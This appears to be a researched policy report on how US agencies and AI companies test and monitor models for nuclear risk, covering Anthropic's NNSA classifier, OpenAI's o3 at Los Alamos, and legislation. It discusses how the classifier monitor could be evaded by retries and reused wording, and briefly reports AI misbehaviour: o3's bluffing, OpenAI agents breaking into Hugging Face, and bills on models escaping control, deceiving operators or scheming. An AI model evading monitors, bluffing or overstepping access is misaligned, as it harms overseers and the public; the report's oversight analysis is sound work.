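The company soon found that, during what it called "recent events in the Middle East", the classifier had wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic did not name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites two months before the announcement. These errors show that the true false-positive rate is above zero and can change from week to week. During a war, many ordinary people ask about enrichment and warheads at once, so false positives arrive in bursts. A small test set written in calmer times would be unlikely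 to include such questions.

Anthropic handled these flags with hierarchical summarization. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues had described the method in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model first condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), into a summary of a few hundred. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing specific exchanges so that a person can check them.

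Sumers and colleagues developed the method mainly to catch harm that isn't visible in any single exchange. One request to click a button on a website looks innocent, but thousands of such requests may come from a click farm, which fakes visits to advertisements. Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. However, those exchanges involved Claude operating a computer, and the team was only beginning to apply the method to nuclear and other weapons risks.

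Anthropic used the method with the nuclear classifier for the opposite purpose, to clear innocent people. A single question about how many centrifuges a country needs is ambiguous, but when it appears among several about air strikes and oil prices, it is clearly about the news. Anthropic says that reviewing flagged conversations together correctly identified these exchanges as harmless. It gave no figures for how many false flags this review removes or how many real ones it wrongly clears.

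Even an imperfect second step could help a great deal. In the worst case above, with 37,000 false flags and 948 correct ones, a summarizer that cleared 95% of the false flags and none of the correct ones would raise the share of correct flags from 2.5% to about 34%. Clearing 99% of the false flags would raise it to about 72%. These rates are also assumptions, but they show why Anthropic could reasonably use a classifier that is too noisy to rely on alone.

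The evidence that the classifier catches real attempts is weaker. In Anthropic's one example, it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the red teamers were not writing prompts for the classifier. But Anthropic did not say how many of their prompts the classifier missed, though it could have counted them, and it did not report catching any outside user.

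The effect of the misses also depends on what Anthropic does after a flag. Its classifiers can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, stop the reply, or lead to a warning or account closure. The company has not said which of these follow a nuclear flag. Suppose the classifier screened every conversation and had a 5.2% chance of missing each concerning one. If Anthropic merely blocked flagged conversations, someone who kept trying would have an even chance of getting one through within 13 attempts. If it investigated the account after the first flag, the same person would almost certainly be caught by the third attempt. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a user who found wording that the classifier missed could reuse it.

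It is unclear whether the NNSA still helps maintain the classifier. President Trump's order of February 2026 did not require Anthropic to remove a safeguard from its own servers, so the company could keep running the classifier without the agency's help. But it would then have nobody with access to classified information to tell it when the list of indicators was out of date.

### Whether Claude has anything to guard

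*Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025) examined whether the classifier would work. The sharpest criticism came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, who has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

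This does not settle the matter, because the classifier is meant to do more than stop Claude from repeating secrets. The NNSA's indicators describe conversations, and a user can reveal an intention to build a weapon to a model that has no secret information. A model can also compile public facts into something sensitive.

Khlaaf's argument about the size of the benefit is stronger. If Claude's answers are no better than a good library, blocking them protects very little, and a flag is mainly useful as a lead for investigators. In its account of the classifier, Anthropic does not say whether it would report a suspicious user to the government.

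### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic called the partnership a blueprint that any developer could follow with the NNSA. It planned to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

The Forum's publications on nuclear risk do not name any company that has adopted the method. Another developer may have done so without announcing it, or built a similar classifier independently, as companies have little reason to publish details of their monitoring. Adopting the method is probably harder than "easily" suggests, because Anthropic describes each company working with the NNSA, which wrote the indicators and would have to check another set of labels. A classifier on a company's servers also cannot screen people who download a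 model's weights and run it on their own computers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a group that plans to develop shared accounts of how attackers might use AI, along with shared tests and safeguards. The group warns that publishing on nuclear threats could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, and says it will release material only after expert review. The only item in the workstream's newsroom is the Axios story on Anthropic's classifier.

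Its main publication so far is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update published in January. It draws on workshops that the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts at the workshops said that progress on weapons risk was difficult without access to highly classified information, so the Forum concentrated on earlier steps, the theft of nuclear material from civilian sites and the sabotage of those sites, rather than on weapon design. It mainly considered thefts of at least 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in enriched uranium.

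The update describes three ways AI might help such attackers. A model could combine scattered public information to find a site's weak points, help plan an attack through several layers of security, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that these uses are theoretical and that the nuclear industry's physical barriers greatly reduce the danger, but it is concerned that those barriers depend partly on attackers not knowing how a site is protected. The civilian industry has long been open with the public, which may have carried less risk when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand.

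A classifier like Anthropic's would probably do little against these threats. The Forum mentioned keyword classifiers as one possible safeguard, alongside removing information from models and publishing less of it, but found that hardly any of the relevant knowledge is specifically nuclear. A question about alarm systems or staff rotas could come from someone targeting a power station, a bank or a museum, and would match few warning signs of weapons development. Since the main obstacle for attackers is obtaining the material, the Forum suggested that testing the defences of nuclear sites might deserve more attention than testing AI models.

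The Forum has reduced its dependence on government secrets by shifting its focus from nuclear weapons to the security of nuclear sites, and it hopes to design tests that need no sensitive or classified information. Any developer could run such tests, without the slow exchange of lists and labels that Anthropic and the NNSA needed. But according to the update, much of the critical information about security procedures and weak points at nuclear sites is itself sensitive or classified, and companies will struggle to design effective tests without it.

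## OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

OpenAI, another member of the Frontier Model Forum, mainly supplies models to the nuclear weapons laboratories. Since 2025, scientists at Los Alamos have used its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for research on a classified supercomputer. Neither OpenAI nor the government has publicly described any test of nuclear risk on that machine, and the models' use there does not show that the laboratory has evaluated them the way the NNSA evaluated Claude.

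### Venado

The supercomputer, Venado, opened in April 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine an ordinary processor with the kind of graphics processor that runs AI models, and 920 chips with only ordinary processors. According to the NNSA (2025), it was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world that August. In its first year, researchers used it for unclassified work on new materials, disease treatment and the power grid.

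Los Alamos National Laboratory had always intended to move Venado to a secure network, and the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) described the move as under way in May 2025. The exact date is unclear. On August 28 the NNSA said the move had happened "earlier this year", while Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, dated it to August. If Keating is right, OpenAI's model spent about three months on a less restricted network before weapons scientists could use it for secret work.

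The move cut off several unclassified research projects. Partly for that reason, Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them around newer Nvidia chips, according to the NNSA (2026). One will serve weapons research and the other less sensitive science.

### Installing the model

OpenAI announced its agreement with the national laboratories on January 30, 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised to work with Microsoft to put o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI made the announcement at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and Trump administration officials, and presented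 the deal as part of its effort to work with the new administration.

OpenAI described Venado as a machine for materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics, and did not mention that it would become classified. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to "a secure, classified network".

By late August the model was running there. The NNSA referred only to OpenAI's latest o-series models, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified it as o3. OpenAI had released o3 publicly in April and a successor, GPT-5, three weeks before the NNSA's announcement, so the laboratories' copy was already a generation behind. It is not publicly known whether they have replaced it.

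The laboratory has its own copy of the model weights. Keating reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. His report is the only detailed account of the delivery, but there is little reason to doubt that the laboratory has the weights, because Los Alamos runs Venado on a closed system with no internet connection, and a model can run there only if its weights are stored on that system.

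Neither side has published the terms that protect the weights. The laboratory operates the building and the network, so it presumably handles most of the daily security. Outsiders do not know which of its staff can copy the files, whether OpenAI can inspect the security arrangements, or what happens to the weights when the agreement ends. OpenAI cannot cut off the laboratory's access remotely, as it can with ordinary customers who use its servers, because the weights are on a closed machine. Recovering the files could also be difficult, because the government generally keeps control of storage used in classified systems.

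The publicly known role of OpenAI's own staff is limited. For the laboratories' nuclear security work, the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would do the review or whether OpenAI could veto a use, the kind of question that later divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. It also did not say which clearances its researchers hold. Without a Q clearance and a need to know, they could not see the weapons data in the work they were advising on.

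### What the scientists use it for

The NNSA named two uses for Venado on the classified network. One was to study how the plutonium in warheads changes over decades. The other was to ensure "effective guardrails against biological threats", which sounds more like safety testing, but the agency gave no details.

Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could help find a high explosive that would not go off when dropped, replace toxic materials and make weapon parts cheaper to manufacture.

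Much of Venado's work on the stockpile is simulation. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so scientists use computers and the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests to check that the warheads still work. Grider described taking a simulated weapon, giving it a fault and blowing it up "1000 different ways". Physics programs have long done such calculations without a chatbot. A language model could help scientists write the code or interpret the output, but Venado's simulations are not evidence of what o3 knows about weapons.

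Keating also wrote that the chatbot now had access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data. That may be true, but a language model can use only what it learned in training, what a user gives it and what other software lets it retrieve. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive data on magnetic tapes rather than on an accessible network. Neither the laboratory nor the NNSA has said which records o3 can reach or the highest classification of data that Venado may process, though weapons research on the machine would normally require permission to process Restricted Data.

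### Hosting and evaluating

A lab that hosts a model on a government network already has most of what is hard to arrange for a classified test. If an engineer asked o3 on Venado about the latch on the fictional Alder warhead and it answered correctly, the secret would stay on that network. Amazon's Top Secret cloud gave the NNSA a similar place to test Claude.

The laboratories also have staff who know both the science and the models. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) says that in May 2024 it became the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give its employees a chat tool for sensitive but unclassified questions. By July 2024, Los Alamos had set up a group to assess AI risks. The laboratories have an agreement in force with OpenAI, which has already delivered its model weights and has researchers with security clearances whom they can consult. A new developer would need months to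 reach that point.

However, the engineer who asks about the latch is trying to do her job. She has no reason to pose as an amateur, disguise a request that the model refuses, or keep pressing until it produces something dangerous. She will use o3's correct answers and discard its wrong ones, and nobody will record them or compare them with what an attacker could have found in a library.

Her experience would also be a poor guide to how much o3 helps an amateur. A weapons scientist can recognise a good hint among mistakes that a beginner might follow. If Los Alamos scientists find o3 useful, that is better evidence that it would help a state's weapons programme, which has its own experts, than that it would help a small group working alone.

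No public document requires the laboratories to report what they notice to OpenAI or anyone else outside government. If o3 produced a correct and secret design detail while helping with another task, the engineer using it could tell only those OpenAI employees who had the right clearance and a need-to-know. Most of the company's staff could not learn why their commercial model had to change.

A model that refused every question about warheads would be little use to the people who maintain them, so OpenAI may have relaxed the refusals in the laboratory's copy of o3. If so, tests on that copy would measure the model's knowledge, not the public version's safeguards.

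Dependence on o3 also creates a conflict of interest. If scientists rely on the model every day, their managers have a reason to avoid findings that could get it withdrawn. The NNSA could reduce this conflict by assigning the tests to people outside the groups that use the model. It could already have tested o3 on Venado without announcing it, since it had the machine and a year's experience with Claude, but the public record shows only that the scientists use the model.

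### The biology experiment

The best-documented joint test by OpenAI and Los Alamos was an unclassified biology test that began before the Venado agreement. In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to measure whether GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text, helped experts and novices do laboratory work. Participants would do harmless tasks, such as putting foreign genetic material into bacteria, that stood in for the steps of making a biological weapon.

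The plan addressed a weakness in earlier studies. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), those studies had found that ChatGPT-4 gave "mild uplift" in providing information that could help create a biological threat, but they had measured only written answers. Someone who knows the steps of an experiment may still fail to carry them out in a lab.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reported the results of a pilot study that was smaller and narrower than planned. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees, none of whom had laboratory experience, and no experts. They also dropped the version of ChatGPT that used video and audio, because volunteers had found it distracting and it kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Five participants used the text-based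 o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

Each participant had about three days to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Participants inserted the DNA on the first day, grew the altered bacteria and switched on production on the second, and prepared a sample for chemical analysis on the third. Anyone who failed one day's work could not go on to the next.

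| First attempt | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed all three days | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better, but chance could easily explain the gap. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, a random split would still put one or none of them in the internet-only group 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and the paper's figures for second attempts are inconsistent. The paper reports one more success in the internet-only group, which would make two, but gives a total of three.

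Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and called the results "consistent with" uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory had been less careful in its publicity five months earlier, writing in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research fund, and OpenAI supplied the models and advice about how they worked.

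Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much and the studies will usually be too small. They preferred detailed observation of where and how a model helps. A larger trial weakens their case against aiming for significance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reported that AI gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks, which gave the researchers some confidence that there was no large effect. They also saw signs of modest help with individual tasks. A trial of that size can rule out a large effect, which a pilot with ten people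 cannot, though the pilot's observations, such as the invented red buttons, are still useful.

This kind of experiment would be hard to repeat for nuclear weapons. In biology, harmless bacteria are a fair substitute for dangerous ones because the practical skills overlap, and a lack of skill is often what stops a beginner. For a nuclear bomb, the main obstacle is getting fissile material, which governments control. Testing whether novices can machine a metal part would measure a relevant skill, but not whether they could get that material.

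### What OpenAI tests alone

OpenAI's own nuclear evaluations of its models have remained unclassified. The company wrote in the GPT-4.5 system card that a comprehensive evaluation would need help from the Department of Energy. It had signed the Venado agreement with three of the department's laboratories four weeks earlier, but evidently did not regard that as the collaboration it needed.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for. The revision moved nuclear and radiological risk from the categories OpenAI tracks for every major model to a list of subjects for further research. That is defensible if, as OpenAI has argued, fissile material is the real obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, but it also made the company's published evidence on nuclear risk less likely to keep pace with its models.

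The copy of o3 on Venado could help fill the gap with little effort. Cleared staff could give it the unclassified questions OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 and a set of classified ones, then do the same with each later model. If the two scores rose together, OpenAI could use its own questions as a rough warning of trouble in the classified material it cannot see. If they did not, OpenAI would know that a reassuring score on the unclassified questions meant little. The laboratories might be able to tell OpenAI whether the scores rose together without revealing any answers, although even that statement would need a classification review.

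In January 2025 OpenAI expected the partnership to lead to broader safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By December it had publicly described joint evaluations with Los Alamos only in biology.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025, a DOE programme that aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by using AI and the national laboratories' computers. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the department on December 18. The memorandum sets up information sharing and leaves specific projects to later agreements, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

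The memorandum builds on work that mostly evaluates whether models are useful to scientists. At one event across nine laboratories, which OpenAI called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, more than 1,000 researchers tried frontier models on problems from their own fields, judged the replies and gave the developers structured feedback. Much of this resembles a safety evaluation, in which experts also grade answers to hard questions. But the scientists were looking for where the models failed to help them, not for help that the models should have withheld, which is what red teamers look for.

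Weapons work is a substantial part of the programme. Scientific American counted seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the 26 the department released. The NNSA's administrator wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks, that the Genesis platform would help improve warhead designs and speed up production. This work does not require anyone to test whether the same models could help an outsider.

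If a model suggests a change to a warhead, the laboratory needs to test how often its suggestions are wrong. Good data on this would also help estimate uplift, since a model that reliably solves a weapons laboratory's problems could probably solve some of a foreign programme's. The DOE has not said whether the people who collect these data will share them with those who assess uplift.

### Security concerns

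The partnerships also give hackers more ways in, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Weapons systems sit on closed networks, which can still be attacked, but much of the related work takes place on less restricted computers and in shared clouds. A thief seeking a company's AI secrets might also find information related to the nuclear programme, or might attack a partner with weaker security instead of the laboratory.

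Jacob Wentz, who wrote the analysis, also worried that the government could mistake ordinary commercial spying on a computer near nuclear systems for preparation for something worse, and respond more strongly. He saw some benefit in this, since the danger of retaliation might deter thieves. He recommended that the government treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure and keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

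These risks apply less to the copy of o3 on Venado than to the wider network of shared data. An attacker seeking the weights of a model that OpenAI was already serving to the public would probably find the company's servers easier to attack than a closed machine in a guarded laboratory. Each laboratory copy would be a more valuable target if laboratories received models before release, as timely safety testing would require.

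Other critics are less worried about theft than about the model's answers. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to Keating's article. One commenter there worried about o3's "catastrophic willingness to bluff" and hoped that scientists used it only for tasks they could check. Another replied that the laboratory mostly simulates how existing weapons age and that o3 was unlikely to be powerful enough to take over, but did not address the bluffing. Laboratory staff told Keating that outsiders misunderstood the work. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, said that critics "think we're building Skynet", the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films.

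The NNSA's administrator wrote that AI can support but never replace the expertise and accountability of human decision-makers. How much protection human oversight gives depends on how easily people can spot a mistake. The volunteers in the biology pilot could see that their equipment had no red button, but a plausible error in a calculation about ageing plutonium would be harder to notice, particularly for scientists who had come to depend on the model.

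## The Department of Energy's legal mandate to test AI models

No publicly known term of OpenAI's agreements with the laboratories requires anyone to test its models for nuclear risk. However, a presidential order required the DOE to test frontier models from October 24, 2024, when President Biden issued it, until June 5, 2026, when President Trump rescinded it. Several members of Congress want to write a similar role into law, and some of their bills would require developers to take part.

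### Biden's 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a directive from President Biden to federal agencies, divided the testing of frontier models among three agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of the models' cyber abilities. Biden expressly excluded nuclear risk from the Commerce Department's share and assigned it to the DOE.

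A memorandum binds agencies but gives them no new power over companies. Biden made the testing voluntary, so a developer could refuse to hand over a model without breaking any rule. The DOE's main duty is also loosely worded. The NSA "shall develop" its capability within 120 days, but the DOE, acting mainly through the NNSA, "shall seek to develop" one in the same time, a requirement it can meet by trying.

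The table lists the duties in sections 3.3(f) and 3.3(g) of the memorandum, with their due dates. Biden did not require the DOE to publish anything, so "unconfirmed" does not mean the department missed a deadline.

| Duty | Deadline | Public evidence that the DOE met it |
|---|---|---|
| Seek a capability for rapid, systematic nuclear and radiological testing | February 21, 2025 | Partial |
| Infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including with Restricted Data | None of its own | Partial, and late |
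| Automated evaluations and a red-teaming interface | None of its own | Unconfirmed |
| Technical and legal tools for moving models in | None of its own | Partial |
| First evaluation of a model, within 30 days of receiving it | April 22, 2025 | Probable, but the timing is unconfirmed |
| Yearly assessment for the president | July 21, 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | May 22, 2025 | Unconfirmed |
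| Pilot project for those tests | July 21, 2025 | Unconfirmed |

The NNSA had a head start on the first duty because it had been red teaming Claude since April 2024. It is harder to tell whether its work became "rapid" and "systematic". A systematic programme would run the same tests on every important model so that staff could compare the results, but the NNSA's known tests cover one company's models, only two of which have been named.

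Biden's memorandum called for infrastructure that could handle Restricted Data and classified threat information. The Top Secret cloud in which the NNSA tested Claude may not have allowed Restricted Data. The NNSA announced its cloud for Secret Restricted Data in June 2026, about 16 months after the 120-day deadline and the same month Trump rescinded the memorandum. Los Alamos had its Venado supercomputer on a classified network by August 2025, but the only work it has described there is research.

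Automated evaluations are sets of questions that a computer asks a model, grading the answers. Once written, they can be run on each new model in hours, which is the only realistic way to keep up with several developers. The red-teaming interface would let experts question any model through the same software and record its replies. Public accounts of the NNSA's work mention neither tool. Anthropic says the agency shares "high-level metrics", which suggests that someone scores Claude's answers, though a red teamer could do that by hand.

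The tools for moving models in had to cover the government's own models, proprietary ones and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models are the easiest to move, because the NNSA could copy one onto a closed computer without asking the company that made it. For a proprietary model, the NNSA and the company must first agree on who may hold the weights, what testers may do with them and what happens to them afterwards. Claude reached a classified cloud through Amazon before Biden signed the memorandum, and OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos more than three months after the company announced the deal, for research rather than testing. Transfers are clearly possible, but neither of these looks like the "rapid" routine Biden had in mind.

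The fifth duty required the DOE only to complete an initial evaluation of "a frontier AI model" within 180 days, so one model was enough. The NNSA's pilot with Claude, which ended in February 2025, probably met this in substance, but neither side has published when a model arrived or when its evaluation ended. The 30-day limit ran from the model's delivery to the NNSA at a suitable classification level, not from its public release, so the agency could have met the limit every time and still finished long after the public had the model. The long wait before the first known tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, would not have counted toward the limit.

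Biden also wanted each model tested both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve its performance. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or improve its technical skill. An attacker who had stolen or downloaded the weights could do the same, so the modified model is closer to the worst case. It is not publicly known whether the NNSA modified Claude.

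The yearly assessment had to summarise the findings on each model, judge whether the testing tools were adequate and recommend any corrective action, including any needed to protect Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Biden's staff evidently foresaw that a commercial chatbot might produce nuclear secrets and that its owner might then need to meet government security rules. The DOE also had to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. Only one assessment fell due before Trump rescinded the memorandum, about six weeks before the second was due.

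### The chemical and biological pilot

For chemical and biological weapons, Biden first gave the DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to write a roadmap for classified evaluations. The DOE then had until day 270 to start a pilot project with the experts, computers and facilities to run the evaluations. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret the results.

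The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". The United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so a secret project to ask a model how to make a pathogen deadlier, and then check whether the answer would work, could look a lot like the start of a weapons programme. Questions about nuclear warheads don't raise the same suspicion at Los Alamos, which openly designs them.

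The public evidence on the pilot is indirect. About five weeks after the deadline, the NNSA briefly mentioned biological guardrails as a use for Venado. The laboratory experiment with OpenAI's o1 was unclassified, so it does not count. The Department of Energy wrote on its AI page that it coordinates the government's assessments of chemical and biological threats, which could describe a working pilot or a series of meetings.

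### Trump's replacement

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum, but he left the memorandum itself in force. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI had suggested that parts of it might survive because those parts put no obligations on private companies, although the lawyers expected conservatives to dislike its focus on risk.

The mandate lasted until June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by Trump, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". Under it, the Secretary of Energy must help plan secure computing centres and a test range for national security uses of AI, work with willing companies to protect their technology from theft, apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, and set up exchanges of data and models with the military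 and intelligence agencies. None of these new tasks repeats the duty to test commercial models for nuclear and radiological risk.

Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, that could preserve the duty to test AI models. Some of the new tasks are similar to that duty. The partnerships with companies may include joint red teaming, but their stated purpose is to keep American AI secure. When Trump ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security, he gave the job to the Secretary of War, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Energy Secretary.

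Observers read the change of direction differently. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in this memorandum and in Executive Order 14409 on models' cyber abilities, which Trump had signed three days earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The second reading fits nuclear testing better, at least on the public text, because a written duty with deadlines disappeared and nothing public replaced it.

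The NNSA can still legally test models after the rescission. Trump's memorandum leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, and the NNSA needs no presidential order to examine a model that a developer offers. It had already tested Claude for six months before Biden told it to. The rescission removed the NNSA's obligation to test, and with it an argument for staff and money when other work competes for them.

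In March 2026, the Department of Energy still described itself as leading, through the NNSA, the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk "on behalf of the U.S. government". The wording closely follows its October 2024 announcement. The March 2026 description predates the rescission of Biden's memorandum, so it shows how the department saw its role while the memorandum was in force, but not the current basis for that role.

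Trump's memorandum also bears on the dispute with Anthropic. He told agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies, including the policy that no supplier may be able to switch off or restrict a system the military depends on. But agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements", which could have allowed the NNSA to keep testing Claude. It is not publicly known whether the Energy Secretary has granted such a waiver.

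The DOE also tests AI for other purposes. In April 2026, it and Lawrence Livermore opened the Mjölnir testbed, described in FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Electricity companies and others in the energy sector can upload a model and attack it to measure how vulnerable it is, including whether it leaks data or obeys an intruder. The NNSA's tests instead measure how dangerous a model's knowledge is.

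### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Presidents can cancel their predecessors' memoranda, so a mandate set by statute would last longer. An early attempt to create one was the Department of Energy AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in 2024. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would have required the department to set up an AI programme with a part devoted to evaluating and reducing risks. It did not become law.

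The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in the Senate that September, went much further. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program offering "standardized and classified testing". The bill covers anyone who, for commercial use, designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic computer calculations). The secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

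Each covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needs, which could include the model's code, weights, training data and details of how the company trained it. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and deployment includes releasing the weights for anyone to download. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

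A developer complies with the bill by participating in testing and supplying what the secretary requests. No clause requires the DOE to finish its tests before a release or lets it keep a model off the market for poor results. A company could hand over its weights, release the model the next day and receive the government's findings months later. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before sale, which is probably what the sponsors intend. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators working on a different bill in September 2026 wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models outright.

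The programme proposed in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include a model escaping human control, deceiving its operators, endangering critical infrastructure, or helping a foreign adversary or terrorist group make weapons, though the bill does not contain the word "nuclear". They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, but it is hard to see how a red team could test one model for its effect on the labour market.

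The programme would have to give each developer a formal report that "clearly identifies" the risks found. The bill does not explain how it could do so when the tests are classified and the developer's staff have no clearance. The same problem limited the NNSA to giving Anthropic high-level guidance. Within 360 days the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, updated every year. The department would have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing an AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

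The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. A year later, in September 2026, the sponsors again asked for a vote, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, and employees of AI companies had publicly warned of the dangers. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting past the November election.

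### Successors in 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, copied the idea into a much larger package, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's summary of the March 2026 discussion draft, in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, includes a DOE programme with the same name and much the same purpose. MeriTalk reported that certain developers would have to submit advanced systems to the programme.

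The ATOMIC Act, the U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), comes closest to what the NNSA already does. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on July 27, 2026. It would direct the NNSA to set up an evaluation programme for nuclear risks only. By July 30 it was before the House science committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

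*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would cover only the largest developers, those that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. Deseret News (2026) reported that a developer would also qualify by using enough computing power, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers would have to give the DOE secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets, which the Hawley–Blumenthal text does not mention. The department would report to Congress within a year and annually after that, for seven years. Neither account mentions a fine.

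The sponsors define an "AI nuclear incident" broadly, covering help likely to serve someone unlawfully developing or obtaining a nuclear weapon, scheming by an AI system in connection with weapons or facilities, and the generation of Restricted Data. Read literally, the last item would cover even a model that repeated a leaked detail from an old magazine, because leaked information remains classified.

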